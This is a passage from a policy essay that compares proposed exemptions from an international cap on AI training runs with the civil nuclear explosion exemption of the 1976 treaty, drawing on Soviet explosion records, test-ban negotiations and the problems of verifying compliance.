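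A narrower check might be enough for some exemptions. Scher and Thiergart describe secure areas within chips that run only programs approved by both sides and keep the data hidden from each side. They propose these for testing finished models, but a similar arrangement could in principle examine training data. For a protein model, an approved program could check that every record contained only the letters that stand for amino acids, and report only yes or no. A developer could encode English text in the same letters, so the program would also have to compare the records with known proteins. Inspectors could then repeat part of the training to check that the developer had used those data.

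There is no comparably simple test for a driving model trained on text and video, because someone has to judge what a model could learn from the material. Scher and Thiergart also warn that the secure areas of existing chips may not withstand an attack by a well-resourced state. It may therefore become possible to confirm purpose without wide disclosure, but only for exemptions limited to a narrow kind of data, and only once the hardware is secure enough.

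### When better monitoring means better spying

Even limited disclosures can together reveal a lot. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) argues that better monitoring technology could make it harder for the United States and China to agree to declare training runs above a certain size and let each other monitor them.

The argument starts from Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman's work on why arms control is rare. As Daley summarises it, the access that shows a state's compliance can also reveal weaknesses that a rival could exploit in a war. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain why this problem is worse for some technologies than for others. Missiles in fixed silos are easy to recognise from a distance. A fermenter can produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and an inspector who checks which one it is making may learn trade secrets unrelated to weapons. Daley places AI between the two, because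 a large data centre is easy to see but may do commercial, scientific and military work on the same chips.

Regular reports of chip use could reveal how often a laboratory starts new experiments, and records of chip failures could reveal how reliable a country's computing is. A state would also have to consider what future AI systems might work out from stored records. These risks would make it want to share less. The other side would then be less certain that the state was complying and would ask for more access, which would increase the fear of spying.

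Daley's main remedy is to design monitoring so that the inspected state can verify what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. The two-set rule did something similar for nuclear explosions by letting the host examine a duplicate of the equipment and giving it a copy of all the data. But measuring a yield took a fraction of a second, whereas chip monitoring would go on for years. Engineers would also find it much harder to rule out hidden functions in a modern processor than in a cable and a recorder. Daley thinks no one has shown that any such system could protect secrets from a hostile state.

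An AI agreement could also give a host reason to fear sabotage. Under both nuclear protocols, the host kept sole control of the explosion, and the 1990 version let it proceed even if the observers' equipment failed, unless the host had caused the failure. By contrast, the draft by Scher and colleagues requires chips to be switched off if the technical body cannot verify their use, and the permitted methods include devices for disabling chips remotely.

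More optimistic researchers answer that new technology lets states verify more while intruding less. Daley accepts that satellites, remote sensors and automated analysis can do some of the work of inspectors inside sensitive buildings. Scher and Thiergart go further, arguing that states could probably verify many kinds of AI agreement even at short notice, given enough political will. Most of the technical methods still need years of research, but Scher and Thiergart think physical access can often replace them.

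This reply is more convincing for checks on a training run's size than for checks on its purpose. Inspectors can count chips, watch them and cut their power without reading any code. To confirm a run's purpose today, they would need the kind of access that Daley expects states to resist. The 1976 protocol suggests a way to limit that resistance, because a country that did not want observers could keep its explosions to 100 kilotons or less. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires full disclosure from 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP upwards, a hundredth of the level at which a developer would need an exemption. An agreement could instead require all the training data only for exempt runs, and a developer unwilling to share that data could stay below the ban's threshold. Inspectors would still have to see the code of smaller runs to enforce the list of approved techniques.

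## What became of the exemption, and whether it helped or harmed the ban

The American civil programme carried out its last explosion in May 1973, before the two governments signed the treaty in 1976, so only the Soviet Union used the exemption. It did so before the treaty was in force, because both sides had agreed to observe the limits while they waited for ratification.

### The Soviet explosions after March 1976

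Nordyke lists 122 Soviet civil explosions (other counts give 124). About three-quarters had yields of 2 to 20 kilotons, and 75 of the 122 took place after 31 March 1976, when the treaty's limits were due to begin.

| Purpose | Explosions after March 1976 | Outcome, according to Nordyke |
|---|---|---|
| Mapping the Earth's crust | 23 | A large body of data, mainly of value to geologists |
| Storage for gas condensate | 21 | Useful to the gas industry, but many cavities failed |
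| Raising the output of oil and gas fields | 16 | Good reported results, but no use on an industrial scale |
| Making heavy elements | 12 | Probably little compared with what reactors can make |
| Other | 3 | A failed attempt to close a gas well, and single explosions in a coal mine and an ore body |

Almost half of the salt cavities at the two main sites failed, and leaking water was a serious problem. Nordyke thinks the oil and gas work never reached industrial use for the same reasons as in the United States.

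The worst accident after 1976 was Kraton-3, a mapping explosion in Siberia in August 1978. The permafrost around the shaft melted, and radioactive gas and particles escaped. Over the whole programme, radioactive gas escaped at 26 sites, mostly when workers reopened the cavities or began to use them. Russia has more than 100 sites with high-level radioactivity deep underground that will need monitoring indefinitely. The programme was secret, so people living near the sites seldom knew about it. In 1979, engineers set off a small explosion in a Ukrainian coal mine to prevent dangerous bursts of gas, without telling local people. According to the official account, the explosion greatly reduced these bursts, but newspapers later quoted the mine's director as saying that it had achieved essentially nothing.

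No observers attended a civil explosion under the treaty. The last Soviet one was on 6 September 1988, more than two years before the treaty entered into force. Even if the treaty had been in force from 1976, the United States would have had no right to send observers, because none of the 75 explosions in that period exceeded 150 kilotons. The largest, at 103 kilotons in December 1978, fell in the range where observers could attend if both sides agreed. The stricter rules of 1990 would have let inspectors attend five of the 75.

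There seem to have been no earlier visits between the superpowers either. In 1961 the United States invited observers from every UN member to Gnome, the first Plowshare explosion, but the Soviet Union refused to take part.

Outsiders could nevertheless count the explosions quite well. In *Known Soviet Nuclear Explosions, 1949-1985*, Sands, Norris and Cochran counted 110 Soviet civil explosions from September 1966 to the end of 1985. Nordyke's list, which draws on later Russian data, has 109 for the same period. Yields were harder to judge from a distance. The formula analysts had long used for Soviet explosions would have overestimated the yields of nearly all the civil ones, some by a factor of ten or more.

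### India and the promise to other states

In May 1974, India set off its first nuclear explosion and called it peaceful. *More on nuclear treaties* (Gilinsky, 2024) gives this as an example of how blurred the line was between peaceful and other explosions. India had not joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so it did not need an exemption from it. But both superpowers had spent years presenting nuclear explosions as a civil technology, which made India's description harder to dismiss.

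No country ever received the civil nuclear explosions promised in Article V of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. According to Nordyke, the United States suggested the article partly to win over reluctant states such as India, Argentina and Brazil. India never joined, and the other two stayed out until the 1990s. The International Atomic Energy Agency set up an office for civil explosions and held five technical meetings between 1970 and 1976. The United States also worked with the governments concerned to study a canal across southern Thailand and a channel from the Mediterranean to Egypt's Qattara Depression. Gilinsky quotes the historian William Burr, who called the article "virtually a dead letter" because American policy treated civil explosives as weapons.

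### A ban on every explosion

The nuclear powers began to negotiate a complete ban in January 1994. The United States, Britain and France wanted it to cover civil explosions, and Russia was willing to accept this. China, which had never shown any interest in civil explosions, demanded a provision that would permit them in the future. It dropped the demand on 6 June 1996 and asked instead for a later review.

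The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature on 24 September 1996. Article I forbids any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion". Article VIII lets a review conference, due ten years after the treaty enters into force, consider permitting underground civil explosions. The conference would have to agree by consensus to recommend an amendment that ruled out any military benefit. The 1976 treaty had also left larger civil explosions to future talks, but it permitted smaller ones in the meantime.

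The review has never taken place, because the treaty is still not in force. By March 2026, 178 states had ratified it, according to the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026). But it cannot enter into force until 44 named states have all ratified it, and nine of those ratifications are missing, including those of the United States, China, India and Russia, which withdrew its ratification in 2023.

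In October 2025, Donald Trump ordered the United States to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries. Mukhatzhanova and Alvira, in *Nuclear Testing*, note that it was at first unclear whether the order meant nuclear explosions or only missile tests. In February 2026, American officials accused Russia and China of secret nuclear tests. They said China had carried one out on 22 June 2020 and weakened its seismic signal by decoupling, which means setting off the explosion in a large underground cavity. Both countries deny testing, as Lederer (2026) reports in *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*.

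The public evidence does not settle the accusation against China. The test-ban organisation recorded two very small seismic events that day, 12 seconds apart, but they were too weak for it to determine their cause. NORSAR, a Norwegian seismic research centre, could neither confirm nor refute a test. The United States has since blown up a tunnel with conventional explosives to imitate a decoupled test and improve detection, according to *U.S. Mimics "Decoupled" Nuclear Detonation By Blowing Up A Tunnel Conventionally* (Trevithick, 2026).

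Neither the United States nor Russia appears to have withdrawn from the bilateral treaties of 1974 and 1976. If both treaties are still in force, they limit any new American or Russian explosion to 150 kilotons, but they do not bind China.

### Did the exemption make the limits possible?

A supporter of exemptions could argue from the 1976 treaty as follows:

1. The Soviet Union valued its civil programme and would not have accepted a limit that ended it.
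2. The exemption let the programme continue, so the Soviet Union could accept a cap on weapon tests.
3. The United States would tolerate large civil explosions only if it could check them on the spot.
4. The Soviet Union therefore had a reason to accept foreign observers, which it had never done before.
5. Having accepted them in principle, it found wider inspections easier to accept later.

The exemption may have helped to secure agreement in 1974. Igor Morokhov, a Soviet negotiator and leading advocate of civil explosions, argued for a civil limit of 400 to 600 kilotons to accommodate a planned canal between the Pechora and Kama rivers. But the Soviet Union's attachment to civil explosions soon weakened. In 1977 it offered to suspend them as part of a complete test ban, and it carried out none during its pauses in weapon testing in 1985–86 and 1989–90. The Soviet Union could therefore have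 managed without the exemption a few years after the 1974 agreement.

The Soviet Union did consent to observers, but it gave up little by doing so. Nordyke says that by the time of the signing, Soviet interest in the canal had waned, and no other Soviet project needed explosions large enough to give observers a right to attend.

It is much less certain whether this consent led to the inspections of the late 1980s. Arms Control Wonk's *The return of nuclear testing?* recounts that the 1974 treaty was stuck in the Senate under Ronald Reagan amid arguments over Soviet cheating. In 1988 the two governments held the Joint Verification Experiments, in which each measured one of the other's weapon tests at the test site. The new protocol to the 1976 treaty reused much of the original measuring procedure, which both sides had accepted on paper.

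But the experiments came more than a decade after the original consent, and by then the Soviet Union had a new leader, Mikhail Gorbachev. In 1987 he also accepted inspections of missile sites under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which had nothing to do with civil explosions. A change of policy in Moscow therefore explains the later inspections better than the 1976 treaty does. The exemption probably made them easier to organise, but there is no good evidence that it caused them.

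### Did it delay a full ban?

The opposing argument also starts from what an exemption permits:

1. Exempt work gives cover to people who want to continue the forbidden work.
2. It also supports officials and engineers who want it to stay legal.
3. These people resist any stricter ban that would end the exemption.
4. An exemption therefore makes a stricter ban slower or harder to achieve.

There are some grounds to suspect that civil explosions served as cover for weapons work. The Soviet nuclear weapons ministry sponsored all 12 explosions for making heavy elements, including the four largest civil explosions after March 1976. Civil explosions also left cavities that could have hidden weapon tests. On 29 March 1976, Soviet engineers set off a 10-kiloton explosion in a cavity left by an earlier one, and the seismic signal at distant stations was about a fifteenth of its normal strength. A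 Russian scientist later told Nordyke that the explosion was meant to enlarge the cavity.

The American programme had mixed motives too. At a 1964 briefing, Gilinsky recalls, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory confided that Plowshare's real purpose was to make the public more comfortable with nuclear explosives, so that a president could more easily use them in war. This account rests on Gilinsky's memory of a private remark and was published sixty years later.

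None of this shows that the Soviet Union tested weapon designs in civil explosions, and it had little reason to, since the same cap applied to civil explosions and weapon tests. It carried out 40 tests to develop explosives for civil use, but all were at weapon test sites and only two came after March 1976.

The talks on a complete ban that began in 1977 provide better evidence of a lobby. Morokhov again led the Soviet delegation and pressed for an agreement that permitted civil explosions. The United States and Britain refused, and Nordyke describes the issue as one of the main sticking points. Outside the formal talks, Morokhov and his deputy suggested three ways to keep civil explosions from helping weapon designers. The two sides could use each other's explosives, give each other complete access to their designs, or develop and make the explosives jointly.

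Similar ideas had come up in the test-ban talks of 1958–61, when it was the United States that wanted the exemption. In March 1961, the United States accepted a Soviet demand for full disclosure of the explosives' designs. But in 1977 the Americans paid little attention to Morokhov's suggestions. Within two weeks, on 2 November, Leonid Brezhnev announced that the Soviet Union would accept a moratorium on civil explosions for as long as the ban lasted. Morokhov's superior soon replaced him as head of the delegation. The talks then stalled over other issues, and the Reagan administration abandoned them in 1981.

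The dispute over civil explosions therefore delayed the talks for months but did not make them fail. The 1976 treaty did not create the lobby for them either, since the Soviet programme had begun in 1965. China's demand in the 1990s suggests that seeking an exemption can complicate a ban even when the country seeking it has no programme to protect. The other nuclear powers opposed the demand for more than two years, and the parties agreed quickly once China gave way.

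The talks also show that an exemption can become more dangerous as a limit becomes stricter. When the same cap applied to weapons tests and civil explosions, weapon designers had little to gain from a civil explosion. Under a complete ban, civil explosions would have been the only legal kind, and Nordyke concludes that no proposal had overcome the advantage this would give a country that carried one out. For the same reason, an exemption from a cap on AI training would become more valuable to a cheat each time states lowered the cap.

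### Whether AI is too useful for the comparison

Governments lost little by giving up civil nuclear explosions. AI would be harder to give up because more than a billion people already use it. The critics in Hatz's review reject nuclear models for AI because AI has such wide uses. The history of test bans supports them in one respect, since Brezhnev's readiness to suspend civil explosions does not show that a government would readily give up medical AI.

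*We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from the UK Prime Minister's Office, proposes an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", under which humans would always keep control of AI. The Compact would cover beneficial use, human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A statement of principles can endorse beneficial use without defining it, but an exemption from a cap would need to specify which training runs qualify.

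A supporter of a cap can reply that it need not take existing models away from anyone. The draft by Scher and colleagues, for example, would let current AI services continue. The right comparison for civil explosions would then be the new models that only an exemption would allow, rather than AI as a whole. The benefits of those models are much smaller than the benefits of all AI. They are also partly speculative, as the benefits of civil explosions were in the 1950s, when a Soviet engineer called the prospects for such explosions "unlimited".

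This reply is sound, but the two cases still differ. Existing models would gradually fall behind what people needed from them, so people would lose more from a cap the longer it lasted. Forecasts about new AI models also have a better basis than the early forecasts about engineering with nuclear explosions, because existing models already do useful work.

The benefits of AI training also spread differently from those of civil nuclear explosions. James Schlesinger, who became a commissioner of the US Atomic Energy Commission in 1971, saw that civil explosions could matter economically only if engineers used them at many sites, each of which might release radioactivity. A successful medical model needs to be trained only once before hospitals everywhere can use it. An AI exemption could therefore be worth having even if it covered only a few training runs a year, which would be few enough for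 inspectors to examine each one closely.
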